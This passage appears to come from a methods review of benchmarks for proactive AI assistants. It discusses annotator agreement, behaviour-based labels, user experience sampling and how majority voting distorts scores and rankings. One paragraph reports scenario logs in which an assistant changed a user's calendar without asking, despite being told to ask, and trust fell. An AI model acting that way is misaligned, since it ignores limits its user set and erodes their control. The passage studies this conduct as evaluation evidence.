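Studies of conversation better show what happens when annotators have more information. In *ProactBench*, a user mentions details in passing and the assistant has to act on what they imply. For example, one user says that the documents for an art installation are final and that the car needs loading after work. A good reply offers a packing list based on equipment they have already discussed, while a poor one just wishes the user luck.

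Seventeen raters judged 60 such replies as "pass", "partial" or "fail". They saw the conversation, a list of the relevant details the user had disclosed, and a rubric describing what would earn each grade for that reply. On the 50 replies with at least two ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.76. Alpha was 0.60 for needs implied by one detail, 0.61 for needs that required combining several, and 0.69 for help offered after the user had finished the task.

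An alpha of 0.69 is not directly comparable with the kappa of 0.64 from the phone study, because the alpha treats "pass" and "partial" as closer than "pass" and "fail". Such weighting can make a large difference. *ProactBench* compared the raters' majority grades with those of GPT-5.4 on 45 replies, and the same labels gave a kappa of 0.45 without credit for near misses and 0.59 with the most generous weighting.

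The team also dropped one rater for agreeing too little with GPT-5.4, under a rule fixed before the study. This rule favours raters who apply the rubrics as the model does. Dropping the rater raised agreement with the model only slightly, from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.50 over all individual ratings.

The result shows that people can apply a detailed rubric fairly consistently. It is less clear whether they would have chosen the same standard themselves, because GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics. If a rubric defines a packing list as a pass, raters don't have to judge whether somebody who has just said they are finished wants more advice, and they might have disagreed about that.

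### Rare labels

The rarity of a label explains little of the variation in kappa between these studies, although kappa tends to fall when one label is rare. The phone study had the rarest positive label and still reached a kappa of 0.64. If 6% of steps truly called for contact, two annotators who were each right on 85% of steps, with independent errors, would reach a kappa of only 0.18. To reach 0.64 while marking 6% of steps as calling for contact, each would have to be right on about 98% of steps.

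Reviewers in HALO's audit objected in about a quarter of their votes. Agreement of 58.75% would give a kappa below 0.2 even if objections had been as common as approvals.

Rarity may matter more for *ProactBench*, though in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 graded the sample as 21 passes, 21 partials and 18 fails, a more even split than in the benchmark itself. Fourteen of the 16 models tested passed less than 20% of the time on help offered after the task is finished. A random sample of those replies would contain fewer passes, and alpha would probably be lower.

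### The question that annotators answer

People seem to agree more when they describe a response than when they judge whether it is good enough. The clearest comparison in these studies comes from two language models rather than from people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both graded 1,109 replies in *ProactBench* as pass, partial or fail, with a kappa of 0.46. Their kappa was 0.78 when they sorted 199 failed replies by type of failure, such as a polite goodbye with no content or a repetition of the finished document.

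The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models sorted the failures using a written explanation of why each reply had failed, which may often have named the fault. But comparing the raters' majority grades with GPT-5.4's shows a similar pattern. Kappa is 0.64 on whether the reply offered anything of substance (counting "partial" as "pass") and 0.43 on whether it offered enough (counting "partial" as "fail"). With 45 replies, this difference could be due to chance.

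Finer categories can also lower agreement, as they did when Pochampally's three annotators moved from whether the assistant should act to which of four responses it should give. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, using data that labels five reasons for speaking, including correcting a fact, supplying data and naming a source. These reasons overlap. If someone misquotes last year's sales figure, the assistant could correct it, supply the right one or point to the report. Agreement between the label and the reason given in the untrained model's explanation was only 0.378, and it rose to 0.474 after the more successful of two training methods. A second model extracted the reason from the explanation, so some of the mismatches may be its errors.

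For the call from the school, annotators would agree almost unanimously on "Is this call from the school?", somewhat less on "Does the parent need to know about it?", and probably much less on "Should the phone ring during the appointment?" A single agreement figure for a benchmark that mixes such questions would be hard to interpret.

### Missing facts

The phone study suggests that missing information doesn't have to cause disagreement. Kahlon and colleagues told their annotators to assume no familiarity with the user and to rely only on the request, the screenshots and the session so far. They examined 100 of the marked steps, and in 89 the assistant needed more information. The annotators were looking for missing information, and both could see that the user hadn't named a station.

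An annotator who has to say what the user needs must guess to fill the same kind of gap. Annotators A and B assumed different reasons for the school's call, but both would agree that the snapshot doesn't give a reason. A benchmark that let annotators answer "it depends on why the school is calling" would record that agreement. The label would also be more useful to an assistant that can ask or look things up.

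Giving annotators the facts doesn't remove all disagreement. The raters in *ProactBench* had a list of every relevant detail the user had disclosed, and alpha was still about 0.6 for two of the three kinds of need. But they knew nothing else about the user, so they may have made different assumptions about what the user already had.

None of these studies had annotators label the same snapshots with a fact missing and with it supplied, or under a vague rubric and a precise one. The studies compared above differ in their tasks, annotators and statistics, so comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. An experiment that varied these conditions on a few hundred snapshots could measure this.

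### One careless rater

A second study in *ProactBench* shows that simple carelessness can look like a difference of opinion. Eight raters compared pairs of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one written normally and the other after the model had seen the rubric. They preferred the reply written with the rubric in 115 of 144 comparisons (80%), not counting ties. This is some evidence that people share the rubrics' standard, at least for help offered after a task is finished.

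One rater preferred the normal reply in 16 of 20 comparisons, accounting for more than half of the 29 dissenting choices. This rater spent a median of only 20 seconds on each comparison, which is very little time to read a conversation and two replies, and was probably not reading carefully. Without this rater, the preference for the other replies rises to 90%.

In a benchmark with three annotators per item, one such rater could make a large share of the items look contested. *ProactBench* could identify the rater because it recorded times and kept each person's answers rather than only the majority labels.

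### Tolerance for interruption

Two annotators can see the same facts and rank the snapshots identically by how much the user needs help, yet give different labels because one of them minds interruptions more. If they ranked 100 snapshots, for example, annotator A might offer help in the top 30 and annotator B only in the top 10.

| | B: help | B: silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: help | 10 | 20 | 30 |
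| A: silence | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 80 snapshots, chance agreement is 66%, and kappa is 0.41. They differ only in where they put the boundary between labels, but a reader who saw only the kappa might conclude that they had different ideas about what users need.

Mendi and Bent show the same effect in a language model. About 13% of the moments in their test conversations call for the assistant to speak. They trained copies of a model on data in which the share was 13%, 38% or 50%, and the copies trained on higher shares scored worse. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence, was 0.455 for the 13% copy and 0.357 for the 50% copy. But the 50% copy ranked the moments about as well as the original model did. Given one moment that called for speaking and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 66% of the time, compared with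 64% for the original. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training had mainly made the model readier to speak.

Graded labels can separate disagreement about which questions are more necessary from disagreement about how necessary a question must be before it is worth asking. The scores in the phone study do this in part. Kahlon and colleagues asked annotators to consider how different users might feel about each question, and the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.78, so they largely agreed on which questions were more necessary. But correlation ignores constant differences. If one annotator had scored every question one point higher than the other, the correlation would have been 1, even though the two would disagree about any question near the line between asking and staying silent. Each annotator's average score would help show whether this happened, but Kahlon and colleagues don't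 report it.

They do report signs that tolerance affected the labels. They examined the mistakes of their two best models and judged 15% of one model's and 26% of the other's acceptable or a matter of opinion. In most of these, the model had carried on without asking and could still have completed the task. A user who dislikes questions might have preferred that.

Differences in strictness don't account for all disagreement, however. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regraded replies that GPT-5.4 had graded for *ProactBench*, each gave the same grade as GPT-5.4 about 60% to 65% of the time. The other grades were higher about as often as lower, whereas a difference in strictness alone would have moved almost all of them in the same direction. The models must therefore also have differed over which replies were better.

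*ProactBench* includes every rater's individual grades, so researchers could run the same check on people. If some raters are consistently strict and others consistently lenient, that would suggest they differ in tolerance, and an assistant could offer a setting for how readily it interrupts. If the raters rank the replies differently, that setting wouldn't be enough, because the assistant would also have to learn which kinds of help its user values.

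## Checking outside labels against what users did or said themselves

Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong about the user. Suppose that between noon and one o'clock a phone user has a 35% chance of ordering a hamburger for delivery, a 22% chance of playing music from a playlist, and smaller chances of doing other things. Three annotators who knew these habits would all answer "order a hamburger" and be wrong 65% of the time.

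The two percentages are an example from *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from ContextAgentBench. Its dataset is one of three that record real people using real devices. Such records can show whether outsiders are right about a user, provided that the label drawn from them reflects what the user wanted.

### Who stated the intent, and when

Yang and colleagues recruited 95 Android users in mainland China, two thirds of them students, to collect data for a month. When users wanted to do something on their phone, they could open the FingerTip app, write their intent in one sentence and choose the kind of place they were in, such as an office or a medical institution. They then switched to the relevant app and did the task while FingerTip recorded the screens and actions. This produced 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, or about 226 per user. Each sentence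 is good evidence of what the user wanted, because the user wrote it before acting. But users chose which intents to record, up to 12 a day, and may have skipped those that seemed too trivial to write down.

In *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 participants in March and April 2024. While the recorder was on, a dialog box appeared every time a participant switched apps and asked why they were using the new one. Participants therefore did not choose when to be asked, and they answered just after opening the app.

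The benchmark contains 72,511 intentions across 52 apps, but only 13,149 of them (18%) come from these participants. Language models wrote the other 59,362 for personas that were based on the participants or invented. All the test data is real, so the scores are still based on what users said.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people's computer use to identify when they needed help, without asking them what they intended. Software took a screenshot every second during more than 500 hours of use, mostly by students, and divided the recordings into 28,528 events. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a language model that can read images, then looked for events in which the person was using an AI chatbot and extracted the conversation. The benchmark treats the 7,222 events it found, about a quarter of the total, as the moments when the user needed help. Although the questions to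 the chatbot are in the users' own words, a model decided which events were requests for help.

| | Who identified the intent | When | Moments without a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The user, in one sentence | Before acting | None |
| Yan and colleagues | The user, when prompted | On switching to an app | None |
| Tang and colleagues | A model, from screenshots | When the user consulted a chatbot | Similar moments with no chatbot |

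People checked all three datasets, but mostly for things other than whether the label matched the need. The FingerTip team deleted poor recordings and private material. For ProAgentBench, people inspected 100 random events and reported that 97.6% of the annotation was successful. One right-or-wrong verdict per event can't produce 97.6% from 100 events, so they may have checked several details of each. Either way, they were checking whether the model had read the screen correctly.

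In Act2Intention, ten annotators rated 90 intentions from 1 (clearly synthetic) to 5 (highly realistic), without knowing where each came from. Intentions from real users averaged 4.19, those generated for personas based on real users 3.91, and those generated for invented personas 3.55. Because the annotators found many invented intentions almost as believable as real ones, an outsider's judgment that a need is plausible is weak evidence that a user had it. This matters for benchmarks whose reviewers mainly checked that each scenario was realistic.

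### How often outsiders guessed what the user wanted

In FingerTip, twenty people who had not contributed data tried to name the user's intent in 400 test episodes and succeeded in 30.3% of them. The models tested on this task had the user's profile, the time, the kind of place and up to 20 earlier intents, but no screenshots. The annotators presumably had the same information. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judged whether each of the models' answers meant the same as the user's own sentence describing the intent.

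| | Matched the user's intent | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Outside annotators | 30.3% | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 16,000 episodes | 26.0% | 0.55 |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max | 12.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 3.1% | 0.25 |

The annotators did much better than the untuned models, which date from 2024 and 2025. They beat the fine-tuned model by only about four points, which with 400 episodes could be due to chance. That model had also trained on earlier episodes from the same users.

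This result doesn't mean that 70% of the labels in other benchmarks are wrong, because the annotators had very little information. Even someone who knew the user's habits perfectly in the hamburger example would be right only 35% of the time. The annotators also had to name the one thing the user was about to do, which is harder than judging an offer. A user who is about to play music might still accept an offer to order lunch. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 7.2% to 11.1% when it could name three intents instead of one.

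In PIRA-Bench, where people saw about thirty screenshots, the evaluators' lists had an F1 of about 94% against the majority view of other outsiders. The FingerTip annotators had less evidence and were checked against the users' own answers, which is a stricter test. There is no way to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two results. FingerTip also doesn't report how often its annotators agreed with each other, so readers can't see whether they tended to make the same wrong guess.

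Further tests with GPT-4.1 suggest which information an outsider most lacks:

| What GPT-4.1 was given | Matched the user's intent |
|---|---|
| Profile, time, place and 20 past intents | 7.2% |
| The same, without the profile | 6.5% |
| The same, without the time | 4.1% |
| The full set plus the first three screenshots | 9.9% |
| The full set plus three screenshots, without past intents | 4.3% |

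Past intents helped a good deal, but the user's profile (facts such as age, sex and occupation) made little difference. Benchmarks that show annotators a short description of the user may therefore be giving them the less useful background. A list of what the user did at the same time on previous days would probably help more.

The two measures of success also sometimes rank models differently. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 episodes, the weaker of two versions of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B reached a text similarity of 0.49, well above Qwen-QVQ-Max's 0.39, but matched fewer intents (9.7% against 12.8%). Text similarity alone would have wrongly ranked it higher, probably because it had learned how users phrase their intents faster than it learned what they wanted.

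Seeing what the user did afterwards makes their purpose easier to identify, but doesn't fully reveal it. Yan and colleagues gave models a description of every action in a sequence and asked them to divide the sequence into tasks and state the intention behind each. The best fine-tuned models divided the sequences perfectly, but their descriptions scored only 0.50 for similarity to the reference intentions, where 1 would be identical. Most of the low-scoring descriptions the researchers examined were too general or left out details. An observer might write "order coffee" where the user had written "order a latte without ice".

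Predicting the next intention was harder. The best model chose the right category, out of about 120, in 54.2% of cases, and in 43.6% for users whose data it had not trained on. An assistant that predicted the intention and then acted on it completed the user's task in at most 22.7% of cases, compared with 47.6% when it was given the user's actual intention.

### Moments when the user needed nothing

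Every test episode in FingerTip and Act2Intention contains something the user was about to do, so an assistant gets no credit for staying silent and no penalty for interrupting at a bad time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their prototype shows its suggestion when the user wakes the phone.

They also tried withholding low-confidence suggestions. The system then showed 40% of its suggestions and completed the task in 29.4% of those cases, compared with 20.9% to 22.7% for the two versions that showed everything. The suggestions it withheld were less likely to match what the user did next. We can't tell from the data whether the user would have minded seeing them.

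ProAgentBench includes moments labelled as needing no help. Tang and colleagues chose moments that resembled those just before a chatbot query but did not lead to one, and left out easy cases such as periods of inactivity. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified 64.4% of moments correctly. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 57.3% without training, 62.1% after training on synthetic examples and 74.0% after training on 741 real ones.

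Judging from the reported scores, about half of the test moments preceded a query. If so, the model that scored 74.0% recognised about 95% of those moments but also offered help at about 47% of the others. The benchmark counts the offers at those other moments as false alarms, although nobody asked the users whether they needed help. A student stuck on an error message might search the web, message a classmate or reread the code for ten minutes. The benchmark would label each of these as needing no help because the student didn't query a chatbot. The team picked the moments without a query for their resemblance to moments of need, so hidden needs may be more common among them than in ordinary computer use.

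Chatbot queries would also be rarer in ordinary use than in the test, where DeepSeek-V3.2's precision was 60.8%. Precision would fall to about 34% if a quarter of moments preceded a query and the rest were as hard to distinguish from them as in the test. Many ordinary moments are easier to distinguish, so the real figure would probably be between 34% and 60.8%.

### Needs that leave no trace in behaviour

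Suppose the parent leaves the medical appointment, has forgotten the missed call from the school, and puts on a podcast for the drive home. A label based on the next action would be "play a podcast". An assistant that instead reminded the parent to ring the school would be scored as wrong, even though the reminder would be far more useful than suggesting a podcast.

People also give up on things, or do by hand what they would gladly have delegated:

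| What the user does | Label from behaviour | Help the user might have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets to ring the school and plays a podcast | Play a podcast | A reminder to ring |
| Tries to move an appointment, can't find the page and closes the app | Look at the clinic's app | Finding the page or moving the appointment |
| Copies fifty addresses into a spreadsheet by hand | Copy addresses, or no need if only chatbot queries count | Copying the addresses |

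In the first two cases the label gives the wrong need. In the third, a benchmark like FingerTip would record the right task, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted to hand it over. Someone copying addresses would probably want to, while someone choosing a birthday present might prefer to do it alone.

A correct prediction can also be unhelpful. If a user opens a video app every evening at 22:00, an assistant that suggests the app at 21:59 will usually predict the next action correctly. But the suggestion saves only one tap, and it might annoy someone who is trying to watch less.

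ProAgentBench defines need more narrowly than the other two, because it counts only help that the user thought to ask a chatbot for. Looking up information and answering knowledge questions make up over 55% of the queries. None of the named categories covers reminders or scheduling, which are among the most obvious jobs for a proactive assistant. ProAgentBench tests whether an assistant can anticipate a request by a few moments, which is useful, but it misses needs that never become requests.

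Privacy rules also keep some needs out of the data. The FingerTip team told users not to upload private information, and Tang and colleagues filtered out sensitive applications, including banking and medical ones. These precautions are necessary, but both datasets probably lack calls from clinics and many other situations where help matters a lot and a badly judged interruption could be embarrassing.

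Despite these gaps, behaviour can expose mistakes that outside annotators are unlikely to notice. Tang and colleagues measured how unevenly people spaced their use of chatbots:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between two uses and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 if the gaps are all equal and approaches 1 if long quiet periods separate short bursts of activity. For real users, B was 0.787. When a language model decided, at the same candidate moments, whether to consult a chatbot, B was 0.166. The standard deviation was therefore about 8.4 times the average gap for people and 1.4 times for the model. Each of the model's decisions might look reasonable to an annotator who saw it alone, but the difference in pattern is a reason for caution about simulated users like those in PARE-Bench.

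### Asking users whether help was welcome

The most direct way to find out whether a user wants an interruption is to ask at that moment. Researchers call this experience sampling. A phone or computer prompts people during their day to answer a short question about what they are doing or how they feel. The answer can supply a label even if the user does nothing afterwards. Act2Intention used its dialog box in a similar way, but only to ask why the participant had opened the app.

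*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu et al., 2026) cites research on notifications showing that a person's receptivity depends on the message, its source and how the person has responded to earlier ones, as well as on whether they can be interrupted. The parent at the appointment might welcome news from the school and resent a discount code from a shop one minute later. The answer to "Is this a good time?" therefore can't provide a label for every offer. A better question would describe the offer, such as "Would you like to know now that the school rang?"

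Outside annotators also can't see some of what determines the answer. Yan and colleagues mention two studies of smart speakers, by Cha and colleagues (2020) and Wei and colleagues (2022), which identified the user's mood, activity and company as important. A device snapshot may show the activity, but it rarely shows the mood or who else is in the room. *Beyond Interruptibility* (Pielot, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017), mentioned in the same review, is more encouraging. Its model predicted when people would be open to engaging with notifications, and did significantly better when it included how they had been using their phones.

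Users' reports have their own bias, because the prompt is an interruption and people tend to ignore it when they are busy. Suppose that half of a user's moments are suitable for an interruption, and that the user answers 80% of prompts at those moments but only 30% at the others. Of every 100 prompts, the user will answer 40 at suitable moments and 15 at unsuitable ones, and so would appear available 73% of the time instead of 50%. Researchers could ask in the evening about the moments when the user didn't answer, but those answers would depend on memory and on how the day had turned out.

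### Opinions about somebody else's day

Two recent studies asked people for their own preferences about written situations rather than moments from their own lives. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* reports a study that accompanies Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment for testing assistants. In it, 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models read and judged 14 scenarios, including four logs of a week with an assistant.

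Timing mattered more to the participants than quality. They accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with the user's ongoing work. When the assistant worked while the user was inactive, they accepted the help in 97.8% of cases, even though the result would need correcting the next morning. In 64.4% of cases, they preferred to wait even when immediate help needed ten minutes of review and did not conflict with another task or deadline. A benchmark that lets annotators choose only "help now" or "silence" would miss this preference for waiting.

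In the week-long logs, the assistant's earlier behaviour affected later trust, which separate judgements can't capture. In some logs, the user had told the assistant to ask before changing the calendar, and it later made a correct change without asking. Average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it began respecting them again. In one sequence, the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well. Trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness. An annotator who saw only the final action would probably have accepted it, and the label would not record the user's loss of trust.

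Language models acting as judges were less sensitive to this kind of mistake than people. They rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for seeming competent, although it matched the simulated user's preferred degree of independence in only 52.4% of cases. When the content was equally good, people chose the assistant that respected this preference in 88.3% of comparisons. The models and the people judged different material, so the contrast is only suggestive.

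In the other study, Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on a week of simulated activity for each of 1,000 invented people. The assistant then adapted to individual users from simple feedback. Thirty-four real participants tried it in scenarios resembling phone use. They preferred the personalised assistant's responses more often than the alternatives', and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort over several sessions. This is evidence that preferences learned from invented people can be useful to real ones.

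Neither study shows what its participants would have accepted during their own day. Someone reading about a busy person at a desk won't be interrupted themselves, so they may underestimate how annoying an interruption would be, or decide too quickly that a busy person never wants one. In this respect, participants in scenario studies resemble outside annotators, even though they are describing their own preferences.

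FingerTip went back to users for one question, asking those behind 200 episodes to rate how well four models' ways of doing a task matched their own habits. A fine-tuned model received the highest average rating, 3.35 out of 5, and a model called UI-TARS received 2.72. But UI-TARS completed 38.5% of the tasks and the fine-tuned model only 12.5%. The ratings could favour the less successful model because the researchers had told users to judge personal style even if the task failed. Users' ratings are reliable evidence only about the question they were asked, so these can't show which assistant the users would have kept.

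### Which evidence suits which question

Outside labels are cheap. Thirty people can judge the same snapshot, and a research team can collect new judgements whenever a new assistant makes different offers. Outsiders' labels are good enough when the answer follows from the snapshot, as with the message limited to the words "kitchen sneakers". They are much less reliable when the answer depends on habits or preferences that the snapshot doesn't show.

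A statement the user wrote before acting, as in FingerTip, is better evidence of what they were about to do. But it can't show how they would have responded to an offer that nobody made. Only the user's answer at the time can show this, or whether an interruption was welcome. Users can answer only a few such questions a day before the questions become a nuisance, so their reports are better suited to checking other labels than to replacing them.

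In a modest study, researchers could show phone owners a specific offer at each of 200 moments and ask whether they wanted it, then give outside annotators the same offers with a snapshot of each moment. If the annotators' majority label matched the owner's answer 160 times, agreement would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 85%.

A single percentage could still mislead if owners wanted few of the offers. The study should report separately the share of wanted offers that annotators accepted and the share of unwanted ones they rejected. These are sensitivity and specificity again, with the owner's answer in place of the majority label. Twenty wanted offers would be too few to estimate sensitivity well. If annotators accepted 15 of them, the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%.

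## What a contested label does to a reported score

Suppose that a share p of people would accept an offer, and that three people chosen at random vote on it. The majority label is "accept" if all three accept, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

P(panel accepts) = 3p² − 2p³

| Share of people who would accept | Panel of three accepts | Two panels give different labels |
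|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 45.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 33.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 5.4% |

If 60% of people would accept the offer, a new panel has a 35% chance of overturning an "accept" label. If 90% would accept, the chance is under 3%. Adding annotators makes the label more reliable, but slowly. When opinion is split 60:40, a panel of nine would choose the more popular answer 73% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 65 annotators.

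### Two assistants and 100 snapshots

Take 100 snapshots on which an assistant can either make a particular offer or stay silent. Everyone agrees about 60 of them, and half of those call for the offer. On the other 40, 60% of people would accept the offer and 40% would prefer silence. An eager assistant and a reserved one both handle the clear snapshots perfectly. On the contested ones, the eager assistant always makes the offer and the reserved assistant never does. Their expected scores, by calculation, are:

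| | Scored against a panel of three | Scored against individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 60 + 40 × 0.648 = 85.9 | 60 + 40 × 0.6 = 84 |
| Reserved | 60 + 40 × 0.352 = 74.1 | 60 + 40 × 0.4 = 76 |
| Gap | 11.8 | 8 |

The gap is almost 50% larger with the panel, because voting turns a 60:40 split of opinion into a 65:35 split of labels.

No assistant can average more than 85.9 across new panels, however well it predicts what people want. To score 95, it would have to match 35 of the 40 contested labels. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer would match that many with about one panel in 800. A score of 95 would therefore suggest that the assistant had learned the tastes of these particular annotators, perhaps from training data they had also labelled, and the extra nine points would not carry over to other users.

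Smaller differences can easily be due to luck. If a new panel votes on each snapshot, the eager assistant's score has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so it could plausibly range from 80 to 92. The spread is much wider if the same three people label everything. In the extreme case, 60% of people would accept all 40 offers and the rest would accept none. The eager assistant would then score 100 with 65% of panels and 60 with the others. The average would still be 85.9, but no panel would produce a score near that.

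Contested labels also affect comparisons between assistants and people. A person who labelled the contested snapshots according to their own taste would score about 81 against the panel, five points below the eager assistant. An assistant can therefore beat human evaluators just by choosing the more popular answer every time.

### False alarms and missed needs

The eager assistant makes 70 offers, and all its false alarms are on contested snapshots. A panel would reject 14.1 of the offers on average, a false alarm rate of 20%. Individual users would reject 16, or 23%. The choice of panel also matters more for false alarms than for accuracy, because a standard deviation of three snapshots is 21% of the assistant's false alarms and only about 4% of its score.

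Majority labels understate false alarms when most people want the offer, but the bias reverses when most people don't. If only 40% would accept, a panel would reject 25.9 of the 40 contested offers, while individual users would reject 24.

Majority labels also hide needs that only a minority of users have. Suppose that 20% of users would want help in each of 100 snapshots. Against the majority votes of three-person panels, an assistant that always stayed silent would score 89.6% on average, even though about 20 of the 100 users would not get help they wanted.

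Some scoring formulas magnify the effect. In PIRA-Bench, Chai and colleagues multiply F1 by a false-alarm score that falls fastest with the first few false alarms. Suppose an assistant makes one contested offer for every five sequences with an empty answer key, and no other offers in those sequences. Its false-alarm score is 1 / (1 + ln 1.2) = 0.85, so the contested offers lower its final score by 15%. If the annotators had included those offers in the key, the assistant would have lost nothing.

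### When wrong labels cancel out

Random errors in the labels lower scores but usually leave the order of assistants intact. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with what the assistants did, an assistant with a true accuracy of a will score

observed accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

If 10% of labels are wrong, two assistants with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 74% and 66%. The better assistant would still lead, but by eight points instead of ten.

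On snapshots where two assistants did the same thing, a wrong label affects both scores equally. Wrong labels can change the gap between the scores only on snapshots where the assistants behaved differently, and each reversed label there moves the gap by two snapshots. If the errors favour each assistant about equally often, they tend to cancel out.

Errors in contested labels don't cancel out if annotators lean towards one style of assistance. Suppose another group of annotators likes interruptions less, and 40% of them would accept the contested offers instead of 60%. The reserved assistant would then score 85.9 and the eager one 74.1, the reverse of the earlier result. More snapshots or larger panels from the same group would make the wrong order look more certain.

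Such a lean could come from which annotators the builders recruit, since parents may feel differently from students about a call from a school. It could also come from the instructions. For example, Lu and colleagues' prompt for ProactiveBench's reward model includes a rule to minimise interruptions by accepting only valuable tasks.

### The top of ProactiveBench's table

The reward model accepted 111 of 223 offers (49.78%) from Lu and colleagues' best assistant, Qwen2-7B-Proactive, and 104 of 216 (48.15%) from GPT-4o. The sampling error calculated from these counts is about 6.6 points either way for each figure, so the 1.6-point gap is far too small to show which assistant makes better offers. If the reward model had rejected four more of Qwen's offers, GPT-4o would have led. The reward model's errors add further uncertainty.

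A paired comparison, which is often more sensitive, doesn't help here even though the two assistants faced the same events. The percentages imply 227 events, and Qwen's behaviour was acceptable at 115 of them and GPT-4o's at 113. Even if the assistants received the same verdict at all but two events, and both of those favoured Qwen, chance alone would make two such events favour the same assistant half the time.

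This comparison probably wouldn't change much with annotators who were more or less tolerant of interruptions, because Qwen stayed silent at only 4 events and GPT-4o at 11.

Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, stayed silent at 160 events. Qwen made an offer at at least 156 of those events. Claude's accuracy was slightly higher, with 119 acceptable responses to Qwen's 115. If annotators had wanted Qwen's offer at three of the events where Claude's silence counted as acceptable, Qwen would have scored higher.

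### Twenty annotators in HALO

HALO uses one annotator per scenario, which protects its comparisons between models from differences in annotators' strictness. Each response also gets only one verdict, so voting cannot exaggerate the gaps between models.

The absolute scores have less protection. Pei and colleagues don't report how much their twenty annotators differed in strictness. If the standard deviation between them were 10 points, and each judged about the same number of scenarios, the average would have a standard error of

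10 / √20 = 2.2 points

Adding the sampling error from 800 responses brings the standard error to about 2.7 points. By this calculation, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 72.88% would have a 95% range of roughly 67% to 78%, which applies only to labels from people like these annotators.

Comparisons between domains are weaker still, because different people may have judged different domains. Acceptability was 58.88% for household scenarios and 50.88% for social ones. Each domain has 40 scenarios, which is the average workload of two annotators. If two people had judged a whole domain, differences in annotator strictness alone would give its score a standard error of about seven points, enough to explain the eight-point gap. If all twenty annotators had worked on every domain, most of that error would cancel out.

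Using the same annotator for both models also doesn't remove a preference for one style. At the 623 checkpoints that Gemini 3.8 Flash shared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, annotators accepted 92 more of Flash's responses. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because its standard error is at most about 25 checkpoints if each checkpoint is an independent case. But Flash's lead came entirely from accepted silences. The models would have tied if other annotators had reversed both verdicts at 46 of the checkpoints where only Flash's response was accepted, which is 7% of the shared checkpoints. Careless errors would hardly ever all favor Pro, but a group of users who wanted more help might well reverse that many verdicts.

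Annotators' judgments of silence affect the acceptability score most for optional opportunities. Accepted silences contributed 10.65 of the 55.85 points in that category, compared with 5.25 of 55.05 points where the user lacked something needed for a future activity.

Pei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict the annotators' verdicts, which raised its accuracy on 400 validation responses from 48.5% to 56.0%. About 55% of all verdicts in the dataset are acceptances, so a judge that accepted everything would do nearly as well. The low accuracy may be because the verdicts depend heavily on who gave them, or because the model is not good enough at the task. A second annotator's verdicts on the same 400 responses would help distinguish these explanations.

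### Relabelling search results

The best evidence that rankings can survive disagreement comes from search engines. In the TREC evaluations, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors mark which documents are relevant to a topic, and researchers score search systems against those marks. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how the ranking of systems changes when different people supply the marks, using NIST's three independent sets of judgements for 48 topics.

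The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order)

NIST's summary slide *Consistency* gives a mean tau of 0.938, so about 3% of pairs changed places. Results were similar with other query sets, measures and types of assessor, and whether the labels came from one person or a group. In NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, rankings based on one judge's labels had a mean tau of 0.956 with the ranking based on adjudicated labels. This is encouraging for benchmarks like HALO that can obtain only one verdict per response.

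*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the study on newer search systems. It measures agreement as overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did.

| | Overlap between assessors | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhees | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| 2025 rerun | 0.15 | 0.897 |

Agreement was less than half as high in the rerun, but the rankings were just as stable, so low agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark's ranking is unreliable. By the same measure of agreement, if annotators A and B each marked 20 of 100 snapshots as needing help and had 8 in common, their overlap is 8/32, or 0.25.

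These results may not carry over to proactive assistants. A search system has to return documents for every query, while a proactive assistant can choose how often to stay silent. If assessors become stricter about relevance, all search systems' scores fall in roughly the same way. If annotators become less tolerant of interruptions, the scores shift in favour of assistants that interrupt less. A high tau can also hide changes at the top of the ranking, where readers care most. HALO's ten models form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 would allow two or three pairs to swap order, possibly including the top two models.

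### Rescoring against individual opinions

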